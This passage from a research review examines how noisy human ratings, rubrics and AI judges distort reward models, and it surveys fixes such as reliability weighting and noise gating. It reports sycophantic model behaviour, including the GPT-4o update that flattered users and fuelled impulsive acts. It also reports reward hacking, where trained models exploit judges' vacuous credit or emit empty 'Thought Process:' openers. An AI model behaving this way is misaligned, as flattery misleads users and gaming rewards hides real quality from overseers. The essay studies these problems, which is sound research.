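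The last column fits the conjecture about prompt writers, because Chatbot Arena's voters rate answers to their own questions. The evidence is only suggestive, since the datasets also differ in their models, topics and instructions. Community Alignment, for instance, recruited people in five countries to study differences in values.

The problem may also come from sources other than raters. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traces sycophancy to the choice of model that generates the answers being compared, even when the preference data are neutral.

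### Does the gap predict what happens?

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on about 8,300 prompts from SycophancyEval, which adds a user's opinion to quiz questions or has the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored the answers.

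Answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. On most prompts, then, corrections scored higher on average, and the theory predicts that weak optimisation would make the model less sycophantic.

To check, the researchers split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N selection to a different language model. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive gap and less sycophantic on prompts with a negative one. Some agreement between the gap and the selected answers was almost guaranteed, because the same reward model measured one and chose the other. More usefully, the researchers also found that a gap measured on answers written on request predicts the drift in answers that another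 model gives naturally.

A version of that model trained with PPO was more sycophantic overall than the version before reinforcement learning. This fits the theory but doesn't test it closely, since the comparison doesn't separate the two groups of prompts. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because the researchers did not control for length or tone. The instruction to support the user included never admitting that the user could be wrong, so a reward model that gives higher scores to confident or encouraging prose would score those answers higher for their style.

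### Cancelling the gap

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy and otherwise changes the result as little as possible. Among all policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the reference model does, they look for the one closest, in KL divergence, to the policy that ordinary training would produce. They prove that there is only one, and that training reaches it by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of each answer that agrees with a false belief:

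$$\lambda \;=\; \max\left\{0,\;\beta\,\ln\frac{\text{average of } e^{r/\beta} \text{ over agreeing answers}}{\text{average of } e^{r/\beta} \text{ over corrections}}\right\}$$

When every agreeing answer scores 0.1 points more than every correction, the penalty λ is exactly 0.1 and cancels the advantage. In the example where agreement rose from 20% to 40%, the corrected policy stays at 20%. The penalty doesn't change how agreeing answers rank among themselves, and it is zero where the reward already favours the correction. It doesn't remove sycophancy that the reference model already has.

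Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs, because calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation. A developer still needs two detectors, one for whether the user's belief is false and one for whether the answer endorses it. Without the first, the penalty would also apply when the model agrees with users who are right. The second could be an AI judge, a small trained classifier or a probe that reads the model's internal activity. All of these make mistakes, and training might teach the model to endorse false beliefs in ways the detector misses, such as by mentioning only the evidence in their favour. Papadatos and Freedman had earlier reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection with a similar penalty, but Shapira and colleagues didn't test theirs in training.

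Penalising one feature can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty while training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, so the penalty worked by that measure. But the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither change. The penalty may have discouraged hedging, because hedging makes answers longer.

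### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

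OpenAI's fuller account, from 2 May, describes several simultaneous changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresh data. One was an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The combined model generally did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the users' reaction than to the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

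OpenAI was in a position to know these facts about its own process, but its explanation of the cause is more tentative. Its "early assessment" is that the changes may have combined to make the model more sycophantic. It believes that they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift. In a shorter account from 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback and doesn't mention the main reward signal. Neither account reports retraining the model without the thumbs data, which would have shown how much those data contributed.

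The theory makes the explanation plausible, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the main reward scores corrections 0.2 points above agreement and the thumbs signal scores agreement 0.4 points above corrections. If thumbs make up 10% of the total reward, corrections keep a lead of 0.14 points, and a policy that starts at 20% agreement falls to 6% at β = 0.1. If thumbs make up half, agreement leads by 0.1 points and the same policy rises to 40%. Adding a useful signal can therefore reverse a behaviour even when the main reward model stays the same.

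They also suggest why the user trial didn't reveal the problem. If users slightly prefer agreement, a trial that measures which model they like will favour the sycophantic one for the same reason the reward did, and a larger trial would only have made that result more certain.

### Is the lean a bias or a preference?

Some leans reflect what people want, and removing them makes the model worse. When Bharadwaj and colleagues compared lists with prose versions of the same content, people preferred the lists about as often as the reward models did. Readers may find lists easier to use.

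Adjusting for style can also remove information about quality. Zilinskas and colleagues compared Compar:IA's ranking of models with a broad index of their capabilities. The correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after also adjusting for length and language. The formatting adjustment made no clear difference, so there is no evidence here that it brought the ranking closer to capability. Better models may format their answers more because the structure helps.

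The most direct way to tell whether raters prefer a feature or what usually comes with it is to change the feature and keep the content fixed, as Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to do. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes a related check on expert judgments of legal work. In 300 comparisons, the researchers regenerated the weaker answer so that the other answer became the longer one, then asked experts to judge again. They caution that even this can't fully isolate a length bias, because good legal work often needs space to cover exceptions and details.

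When raters favor answers that agree with them, it also matters whether they would still do so if they were better informed. A rater who likes an answer saying that muscle turns into fat, but rejects it on learning that this is false, never wanted agreement for its own sake. If the rater still prefers a gentle tone when both answers are accurate, the developer has good reason to teach the model that tone.

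Personal advice is harder, because people may keep preferring advice that harms them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people read a reply to an invented conflict, and in the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants were randomly assigned either a model that endorsed the user's actions or one that didn't.

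In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. They also judged themselves (or the user in the story) to be more in the right, by 62% in the invented conflicts and 25% in the real ones. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship fell by 28% and 10% respectively. The experiments measured people's immediate intentions, not their later behaviour.

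A reward model that learned from these ratings would correctly predict participants' preferences. Whether it should learn those preferences depends on what the reward is for, and asking more people which answer they like can't settle that. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help when users later discover that the advice was bad, but someone who never apologised to a friend because a chatbot took their side may remain satisfied with the advice.

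## Do written rubrics and AI judges remove the ambiguity?

A rubric replaces the question of which answer is better with several narrower ones, such as whether an answer lists a drug's side effects or asks for the patient's age. Raters no longer have to decide what to look for. But whoever writes the rubric still decides what to include, how to phrase it and how much each criterion counts, and the AI judge still has to interpret the wording.

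### Choosing and weighing the criteria

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks how to get to campus. Answer A meets two of the rubric's four criteria by naming two ways to travel and mentioning the cost. Answer B meets the other two by recommending one option and being brief (at most 12 words). If A's criteria have weights of 0.35 each and B's have weights of 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, B wins by the same margin. Two judges could therefore agree on which criteria each answer meets and still not know which answer is better.

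AI judges often pick a winner even when told not to. Pan, Xia and colleagues gave six open-weight models the results on each criterion for 1,345 pairs in which each answer was better on at least one criterion. The instructions told the judges to declare no winner for such pairs and not to count which answer won on more criteria. Depending on the model, they still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of the pairs. Whenever a judge picked the same answer in both orders of presentation, that answer had won on more criteria. Models that reasoned before answering broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments. But reasoning can't determine how much each criterion should count if the rubric doesn't say. Since a reward has to be a single number, training always involves a choice about how to resolve the conflict, even if that choice is to weight every criterion equally.

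The number of criteria is also a choice. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese test with 2,500 medical cases, uses exactly 30 criteria per case. In a pilot, shorter rubrics missed important content and longer ones spread the score over minor details. When physicians wrote their own answers to 285 of the cases, those answers met an average of only 10.2 of the 30 criteria. A model trained on these rubrics would probably learn to write more exhaustive answers than doctors do, which only some patients would welcome.

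Weights also don't show how well a criterion separates good answers from bad ones. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) estimates this, along with each criterion's difficulty, using a method from exam design. Two answers with the same number of points can then receive different rewards. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with these rewards met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria, based on one training run per method. The method assumes that all criteria measure one underlying quality. That doesn't hold in the campus example, where an answer has to give up brevity to be more complete.

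Splitting a judgment into criteria may also move disagreement to the criteria rather than remove it. Pan, Xia and colleagues looked at raters in MultiPref who had scored individual criteria and given an overall preference. They selected comparisons in which one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. When the scores were the rater's own, the rater preferred the other answer overall in only 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When the scores were averages from other raters, this rose to 28.8%. Raters rarely contradicted their own criterion scores, but they often disagreed about what those scores should be. The 0.6% may be too low, because a rater who already has a favourite can adjust the individual scores to fit.

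### Wording that rewards the wrong answer

A criterion can be clear and still miss the point of a request. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who fluently summarises an economics article in Spanish and asks for help improving their Spanish. A rubric based only on the literal request would reward lists of beginner's vocabulary. Using this rubric as a reward would teach the model to ignore the evidence that the user is already fluent.

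Other criteria fail because the judge applies them too broadly. One asked that a poem "avoid alliteration", and the judge flagged the words "his heart". The rubric writers fixed this by specifying the repetition of initial stressed consonants. They test every criterion by grading an answer by hand and checking that the judge agrees. They then edit the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and check that the judge's verdict changes too. They also warn against splitting criteria too finely, because a confidently wrong answer can then earn credit for superficial similarities to a right one. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts with such rubrics raised the share of criteria it met on new prompts by 15.5 percentage points, but this result doesn't show how much the checks on wording contributed.

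Judges also give credit for things an answer doesn't contain. Fan and Yoon (2026) call this "vacuous credit" in *MetaRubric*. In their example, a patient who has had a stent fitted asks how often to attend check-ups and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only remarks that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met. This mistake is harder to defend if the criterion is worded "asks for the patient's location" instead of "considers the patient's location", which invites it.

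To measure the problem, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted generic statements and left the required content in place, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 93.1% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 95.0%. The required content therefore affected the verdict, but much less than it should have.

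One such mistake can reverse the direction of training. Suppose three answers score 0.6 and a fourth deserves 0.5. An undeserved 0.2 raises the fourth to 0.7. The fourth answer's score moves from 0.075 below the group's average to 0.075 above it, so training makes that answer more likely instead of less.

Generic remarks are easy to produce, so a model can learn to earn this credit by making them. When Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench, the medical dataset described earlier, the reward rose while the score from a panel of three stronger judges fell. The panel counted a criterion as met only if all three judges agreed, which makes its scores low but doesn't explain why they fell during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a more extreme case, in which a judge accepted answers that merely opened as if reasoning would follow. After training, 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought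 Process:".

### Do physicians agree on what meets a criterion?

Even experts applying a written criterion often disagree, as HealthBench's physicians did. The dataset's developers compared graders using macro-F1, which gives the verdicts "met" and "not met" equal importance, so that agreement on the common verdict can't hide disagreement on the rare one. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0.5 for two graders who answer at random. In a sample of 3,000 judgments, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that macro-F1 was 0.681 between physicians and 0.707 between physicians and GPT-4.1, the AI judge. GPT-4.1 thus agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. Its verdicts weren't necessarily more correct than theirs, since the physicians it was compared with contradicted one another.

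Better wording would probably remove only a small part of this disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the choice of criterion explains 15.8% of the variation in verdicts but only about 4% to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagree. Physicians disagreed slightly more on criteria that called for a value judgment than on those that called for a check of fact or procedure, but this difference and two measures of length together explained only about 1% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the disagreement seems to depend on how a particular answer fits a particular criterion.

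Borderline answers are one reason raters still disagree when they use a written rubric. In *ClinConsensus*, two groups of physicians applied the same criteria to the same answers, and their agreement, measured by macro-F1, ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on which model wrote the answers. Agreement was often low for plausible answers that implied something without stating it, such as when a patient should seek emergency care. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity, where a term has several meanings, from vagueness, where the meaning is clear but its boundary is not. A longer definition can settle which meaning of "harmful" applies, but some answers will still fall near the boundary.

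Such cases may become more common as a model improves. In *Autorubric* (2026), two AI judges assessing research reports gave the same verdict on 78.5% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.53. Their kappa was 0.65 for reports from the weakest of the three systems and 0.40 for those from the strongest. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) also found that AI judges were least consistent about high-quality answers. But the physicians in *ClinConsensus* agreed unusually well about GPT-5.2, the highest-scoring model.

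AI judges may also apply a different standard from people. In *ClinConsensus*, GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) suggests that AI judges may read a criterion literally where human raters rely on shared conventions. For example, a teacher who knows that a language learner wrote an essay may apply "good cohesion" more leniently than a literal reading would allow. The study couldn't distinguish this explanation from others, such as a general tendency to avoid top marks.

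### Asking the same judge five times

An AI judge can give different verdicts on the same answer because, like any language model, it samples its reasoning. *RAR²* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Tencent and three universities, measures this inconsistency during training and drops the criteria it affects most.

Suppose a judge has probability q of passing a particular answer on a particular criterion. Each verdict v is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Across a group of answers, the variance of the verdicts has two parts:

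$$\operatorname{Var}(v)\;=\;\operatorname{Var}(q)\;+\;\mathbb{E}\,[\,q(1-q)\,]$$

The first part comes from stable differences between the answers, which training should use. The second comes from the judge's inconsistency. It is zero if the judge always gives the same answer the same verdict, and largest if every answer has an even chance of passing. Averaging K verdicts on each answer divides the second part by K and leaves the first unchanged, as it does with several human raters.

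A single verdict per answer gives only the sum. The table shows invented verdicts from a judge that assessed four answers five times on each of two criteria. If we look only at the first verdicts, the criteria seem identical, because answers 1 and 2 pass both and answers 3 and 4 fail both.

| | "Asks where the patient lives" | "Is suitably cautious" |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 1 1 1 1 1 (average 1.0) | 1 0 1 0 1 (average 0.6) |
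| Answer 2 | 1 1 1 1 0 (average 0.8) | 1 0 0 1 0 (average 0.4) |
| Answer 3 | 0 0 1 0 0 (average 0.2) | 0 1 1 0 1 (average 0.6) |
| Answer 4 | 0 0 0 0 0 (average 0.0) | 0 1 0 1 0 (average 0.4) |
| Variance of the four averages | 0.227 | 0.013 |
| Part expected from inconsistency | 0.020 | 0.060 |
| Estimated stable part | 0.207 | 0 |
| Stable share | 91% | 0% |

The estimated inconsistency for each answer is the number of passes times the number of fails, divided by K(K − 1), which is 20 for five verdicts. The average over the four answers is 0.10 for the first criterion and 0.30 for the second. Dividing these averages by five gives the inconsistency that remains after averaging the verdicts. For the second criterion, this is more than the total variance of the averages, so the stable part is estimated as zero.

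Averaging alone doesn't solve the problem under GRPO. If the answers differed only on the second criterion, GRPO would rescale that criterion's averages of 0.6 and 0.4 into advantages of +1 and −1.

Estimates like those in the table are rough when the group is small, so Yin and colleagues use a statistical model to calculate the probability that stable differences make up at least half of the variance in the averages. The stable differences' share of the variance follows the Spearman–Brown formula, with repeated verdicts in place of raters. If the probability is below 0.55, the gate drops the criterion for that group of answers, and the remaining criteria make up the reward. The gate still keeps a criterion if there is too little evidence to judge it or if the rubric gives it a very high weight. Without the exception for high weights, the model being trained could stop learning about important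 matters that are hard to judge, such as suitable caution.

The researchers trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, on expert-written tasks in medicine, finance, law and other fields. Each prompt had 16 answers, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, judged every answer five times. A criterion counted as unstable if the judge's verdicts on it varied by more than a set amount, which roughly means that the judge contradicted itself on more than a quarter of the answers. On HealthBench, unstable criteria made up more than 40% of the learning signal. The gate removes only some of these criteria, because it keeps an unstable one if the differences between answers are large enough.

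On average, the gate raised test scores from 30.6% to 33.7% for the smaller model and from 43.9% to 47.5% for the larger one. The comparison method also averaged five verdicts, so averaging doesn't explain the gain. Having fewer criteria doesn't explain it either. On HealthBench, the smaller model scored 46.2% with every criterion, 49.7% with the gate and 43.1% when the researchers removed the same share of criteria at random. The gate's scores also varied the least of the four methods tested in eight of ten comparisons, although each spread was measured over only three runs and is therefore a rough estimate.

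The result depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.40, the gate dropped under 2% of criteria and barely helped. At 0.70, it dropped 26% of HealthBench criteria, and the score fell to 44.6%, below the score for training without a gate. Yin and colleagues cite this comparison to support their choice of 0.55, but it uses the same test questions as the main results, so the reported gains may be somewhat overstated.

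The same AI model also judged the answers in both training and testing, so a blind comparison by human experts is more convincing. On 72 of 100 medical questions, the experts preferred the gated model's answer. They preferred the other model's on 9, and 19 were ties. On finance and law questions, the count was 79 to 18.

### Consistent verdicts can be wrong

Greedy decoding, in which a judge always chooses the most likely next token instead of sampling, is an easy way to make the judge more consistent. Yin and colleagues found that it made verdicts more stable but lowered agreement with human experts by more than 15%, compared with letting the judge sample and reason at length. Greedy decoding can turn random errors into recurring ones, which are more harmful even though they make the judge look consistent.

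The gate has the same limitation, because it measures whether a verdict is repeatable, not whether it is right. The researchers therefore compared the training signal with experts' labels. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, agreement on finance and law tasks rose from 72.2% without the gate to 95.9% with it. If all other verdicts and labels had stayed the same, dropping criteria could have added at most about 14 points, because the gate and the experts agreed on dropping 13.6% of the judgments. Some of the remaining increase may come from a difference in instructions, since the experts could choose "drop" only when they labelled judgments for the gated method.

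Making AI judges agree more with one another doesn't necessarily make them agree more with people. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, used five judges from three companies to find the criteria on which AI judges disagreed most, then had a language model rewrite those criteria. On a set of news summaries, Krippendorff's alpha between the judges rose by 0.069. Rewriting the same number of other criteria had little effect, so the method had found wording that divided the judges. But the judges' agreement with human experts didn't measurably change (a difference of −0.007, 95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). On HealthBench and a set of dialogues, the rewriting didn't clearly improve either kind of agreement.

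AI judges can agree for reasons that have little to do with quality. In a test of three leading judges, *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* found that just giving them the same rubric structure restored 62% of their total agreement. The paper argues that judges often write sophisticated critiques but base their scores on shared surface cues.

### Nine judges, two independent votes

A panel of AI models should correct its members' mistakes if those mistakes are independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer.

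Kohli recorded which items each model got wrong and calculated the correlation between every two models' errors. The average was 0.391. A standard formula from survey research then gives the number of independent votes that k judges are worth, where φ̄ is that average correlation:

$$n_{\text{eff}}\;=\;\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\varphi}\;=\;\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391}\;\approx\;2.2$$

As k grows, the result approaches 1/0.391, or about 2.6, so even a thousand judges with errors this similar would be worth fewer than three independent ones. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

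On items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable minority readings, since people also disagreed about many of the sentences, but that doesn't explain most of the correlation. Using models from different developers barely helped, because the average correlation was 0.39 between models from different developers and 0.44 between models from the same developer. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. By a similar calculation, panels of people were worth about four to six votes.

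The result was almost the same, at 2.0 votes, when the models chose the better of two chatbot answers. Newer models now exist. Kohli also didn't test rubric grading, where narrower questions might produce less similar mistakes. But the judges that Fan and Yoon tested made the same kind of mistake on narrow criteria, giving credit for content that wasn't there.

In training, a panel can still reduce the inconsistency of individual judges, but it can't remove a mistake that most of them share. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between Kohli's panel and independent judges. The one exception was an unstable method that did better on one dataset but worse than a simple majority vote on another. Gupta and Joshi found one study in which accounting for the correlation between judges helped more, but neither that study nor Kohli's tested such methods in reinforcement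 learning.

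## What reduces the damage?

The right remedy depends on why the raters disagreed. A developer can rewrite an unclear task, give careless raters less weight, and correct a reward model that has drifted from expert opinion, but these fixes don't resolve disagreements between people who want different things.

### Making the task gradable

The easiest remedy is to clarify the task before training. OpenAI recommends having qualified experts answer it independently, with only the instructions and information the model will receive. Its companion guide, *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases*, calls a task "too fuzzy" if two careful people often disagree about the solution. In that case, the developer should rewrite the prompt, add context or split the task into clearer parts until the experts agree.

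This check takes little work for the small datasets OpenAI has in mind. They start at several dozen to a few hundred examples, so two experts could answer all of them. If the experts agree on 45 of 50, the true agreement rate is probably between 79% and 96%, which is precise enough to identify a hopeless task.

The advice will still apply after OpenAI retires its fine-tuning service. OpenAI closed the service to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers won't be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. OpenAI's *Deprecations* also lists a shutdown date of 23 October 2026 for o4-mini, the only model that reinforcement fine-tuning supported.

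OpenAI's security-policy example shows how a developer can make an ambiguous question gradable. A customer asks whether a company encrypts data in transit, which its policy doesn't mention. If the only labels were "yes" and "no", the reward would depend on which expert wrote the label. One careful expert could answer "yes", because a company that strongly encrypts its stored data almost certainly encrypts its traffic too, while another could answer "no", because the policy doesn't promise it.

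The third label, "needs review", lets both experts agree that the policy doesn't cover the point. It also lowers the chance that a random guess is right from a half to a third. OpenAI recommends such changes because rewarding a lucky guess also rewards whatever faulty reasoning came before it.

The customer wanted to know whether the data is encrypted, but the model learns to report what a document covers, so a human reviewer still has to make the harder judgment. If customers mostly ask about points the policy leaves open, a model could score very well and still save the company little work.

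Some ambiguity also remains at the new boundary between "yes" and "needs review". Another question in the example asks whether the company has had an outside security audit or penetration test in the past 12 months. The reference label is "needs review" because the policy mentions only compliance with standards such as SOC 2. An expert who knows that SOC 2 reports come from outside auditors could argue for "yes".

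Where careful reading isn't enough, a panel can agree on the labels. According to NBC Miami, the health-care AI company Ambience did this to test a model it had trained with OpenAI's service to assign ICD-10 codes, a standard set of diagnosis codes. Expert clinicians reviewed complex cases and agreed on the right codes, and Ambience then compared the model's accuracy with that of 18 other doctors.

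A panel's agreement is weaker evidence than independent agreement, since some members may have given in to others. A doctor who reads an unclear case differently from the panel counts as wrong, even if the reading is defensible. That may be acceptable for diagnosis codes, which exist to make records uniform, but it is harder to justify in the psychiatrists' dispute over how often a chatbot should remind users that it isn't a professional.

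### Giving unreliable raters less weight

When raters share a standard but some are careless, a developer can estimate each person's reliability from the votes alone. Dawid and Skene's classic 1979 method starts with a provisional answer to each question, such as the majority vote. It estimates how often each rater matches those answers, recalculates the answers with more weight on the reliable raters, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

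Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. If the first prefers answer A and the others prefer B, a majority vote picks B. But the first rater's vote multiplies the odds of A by 0.9/0.1, or 9. Each of the other votes multiplies the odds of B by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, for a combined 2.25. If A and B were equally likely before the votes, the odds are now 4 to 1 in favour of A.

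*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) introduces RGPO, a method that accounts for rater reliability in preference training. RGPO estimates how often each rater chooses A, B or a tie for each possible true preference. It drops pairs that it classes as ties and gives the remaining contested pairs less weight. The researchers added it to DPO and two DPO variants, SimPO and IPO, and tested it on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 with two base models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

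RGPO raised 32 of the 36 reported scores, and 15 of the gains were statistically significant. Ten of those 15 came from SimPO, which performed poorly on HelpSteer2. On that dataset, ordinary SimPO cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 31.6% to 12.3%. With RGPO, the win rate was 25.6%, still below the original 31.6%.

The gains with DPO were smaller. The table shows win rates for the Llama model on MultiPref. An AI judge compared its answers with those of older GPT-4 models. The first column adjusts for length.

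| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, all raters equal | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Less weight on contested pairs only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Least confident pairs removed | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Reliability estimates only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the improvement came from the reliability estimates, but they also changed which pairs remained in the data. They raised the share of pairs classed as ties from 12% to 29% on MultiPref and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. Removing pairs for which raters reported low confidence produced about half of the gain on Arena-Hard, so part of RGPO's benefit may come from discarding near-ties.

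It is also uncertain how well RGPO identifies careless raters. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of scores as if it were one person. These positions showed different scoring patterns, but RGPO's improvement on this dataset is weak evidence that it found bad raters. In MultiPref, many of the lowest reliability scores belonged to people who had rated too few pairs for a stable estimate.

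### When a minority looks careless

Reliability estimates assume that each question has one true answer. Huang and colleagues say they don't mean to force a single objectively correct answer, but their method either trains on one winner per pair or drops the pair.

Suppose 80% of raters apply one standard and 20% apply another, all without error, and the two standards conflict on 40% of questions. A method that starts from majority votes will rate the larger group as nearly always right and the smaller group as right only 60% of the time. If it estimates the two groups' reliability at 99% and 60%, one vote from the larger group will outweigh 11 from the smaller.

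Reliability weighting can leave the minority with less influence than a simple vote would. In a simple vote with five random raters per question, the minority would win about 6% of the conflicts by happening to have more raters, and reliability weighting would remove those wins.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, studied this problem using artificial data, where the true views are known. They simulated 150 raters in two groups, with 80% in one and 20% in the other, and collected five labels for each of 500 questions. They varied how often the groups disagreed and how often raters answered at random. As disagreement rose, majority voting and four established reliability models all became less accurate about the smaller group's views. With two possible labels, this decline is unavoidable for a method that returns one answer per question. If the method always recovers the larger group's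 view and the groups disagree on 40% of questions, it is right about the smaller group's view on only 60%.

NUTMEG, a method developed by Ivey and colleagues, estimates a separate answer for each group of raters. A rater counts as careless for departing from their own group's answer rather than from everyone's. In a test with two groups, NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' views. Its estimates of raters' competence correlated with their true competence at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an established model. Ivey and colleagues warn that developers who use the older models may mistake good raters who systematically disagree for bad ones.

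NUTMEG needs a group label for every rater, based on a questionnaire or on patterns in their answers. It also assumes that careful members of a group always agree. That assumption would fail for HealthBench, where most disagreement didn't follow stable differences between physicians. In simulations where groups rarely disagreed, NUTMEG overestimated how often they did, so it can treat noise as a difference of opinion.

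### Training a reward model to ignore suspect labels

A developer with only one label per answer can't compare raters, but can compare each label with the labels on similar answers. This is the approach of Pan and colleagues, whose noise estimates appeared earlier. Their method, SelectiveRM, matches labelled answers to the reward model's predictions as cheaply as possible. Matching the label on answer i to the prediction for answer j costs

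$$\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2+\ell(r_i,\hat r_j)$$

The first term is the squared distance between the two texts, each represented as a list of numbers that captures its meaning. The second is the error between the label r_i and the predicted score r̂_j. A label can be matched with a low total if the model gives similar texts scores close to that label. Training uses only a chosen share of the matches, κ, and leaves out those with the highest totals.

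The researchers flipped labels in three datasets, trained small reward models and tested them on unflipped labels. SelectiveRM, a method for handling noisy labels, reduced the mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best of 15 other such methods came close, with errors of 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062.

The better reward models also produced somewhat safer policies. After GRPO training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.745 for safety on HarmBench, a test with harmful requests, when trained with SelectiveRM's reward, and 0.727 with a reward model trained the ordinary way. The largest gain on the three safety tests was from 0.217 to 0.268.

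These experiments use artificial errors, so they can't show what happens to sincere disagreement. Like the noise estimates, the method can't distinguish a misclick from the label of the only rater who noticed a danger. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on correct labels being more consistent with similar examples than wrong labels.

The developer also has to choose κ, which worked best at roughly one minus the share of wrong labels. A developer who trusted Cleanlab's estimate for HH-RLHF would leave out about two in five labels, some of which are probably correct.

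### Should developers discard contested pairs?

An early study found that keeping only pairs with high agreement makes reward models worse, even though it seems the safest option. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) used OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries. All 22 raters had chosen the same summary in one pair, while they had split 11 to 11 on another. The researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each of four sets of 2,000 pairs: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a balanced mixture of levels, and a random selection.

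The mixture gave the most accurate reward model on 1,267 held-out pairs, and the low-agreement set gave the least accurate. A small summariser trained with the mixture's reward model also produced the summaries that overlapped most with reference texts.

The reward models also learned different things from different training sets. The table shows how closely each model's scores followed expert ratings of news summaries, measured by Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

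| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | **0.75** | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Mixture | **0.54** | 0.35 | 0.64 | **0.74** |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | **0.76** | 0.60 |

Raters easily agree when one summary is much worse, so unanimous pairs mainly teach a model to recognise obvious faults. Closer pairs can show how raters weigh one quality against another. An even split teaches almost nothing if the two summaries are paraphrases, but if one is more complete and the other is easier to read, it suggests that raters value those advantages about equally.

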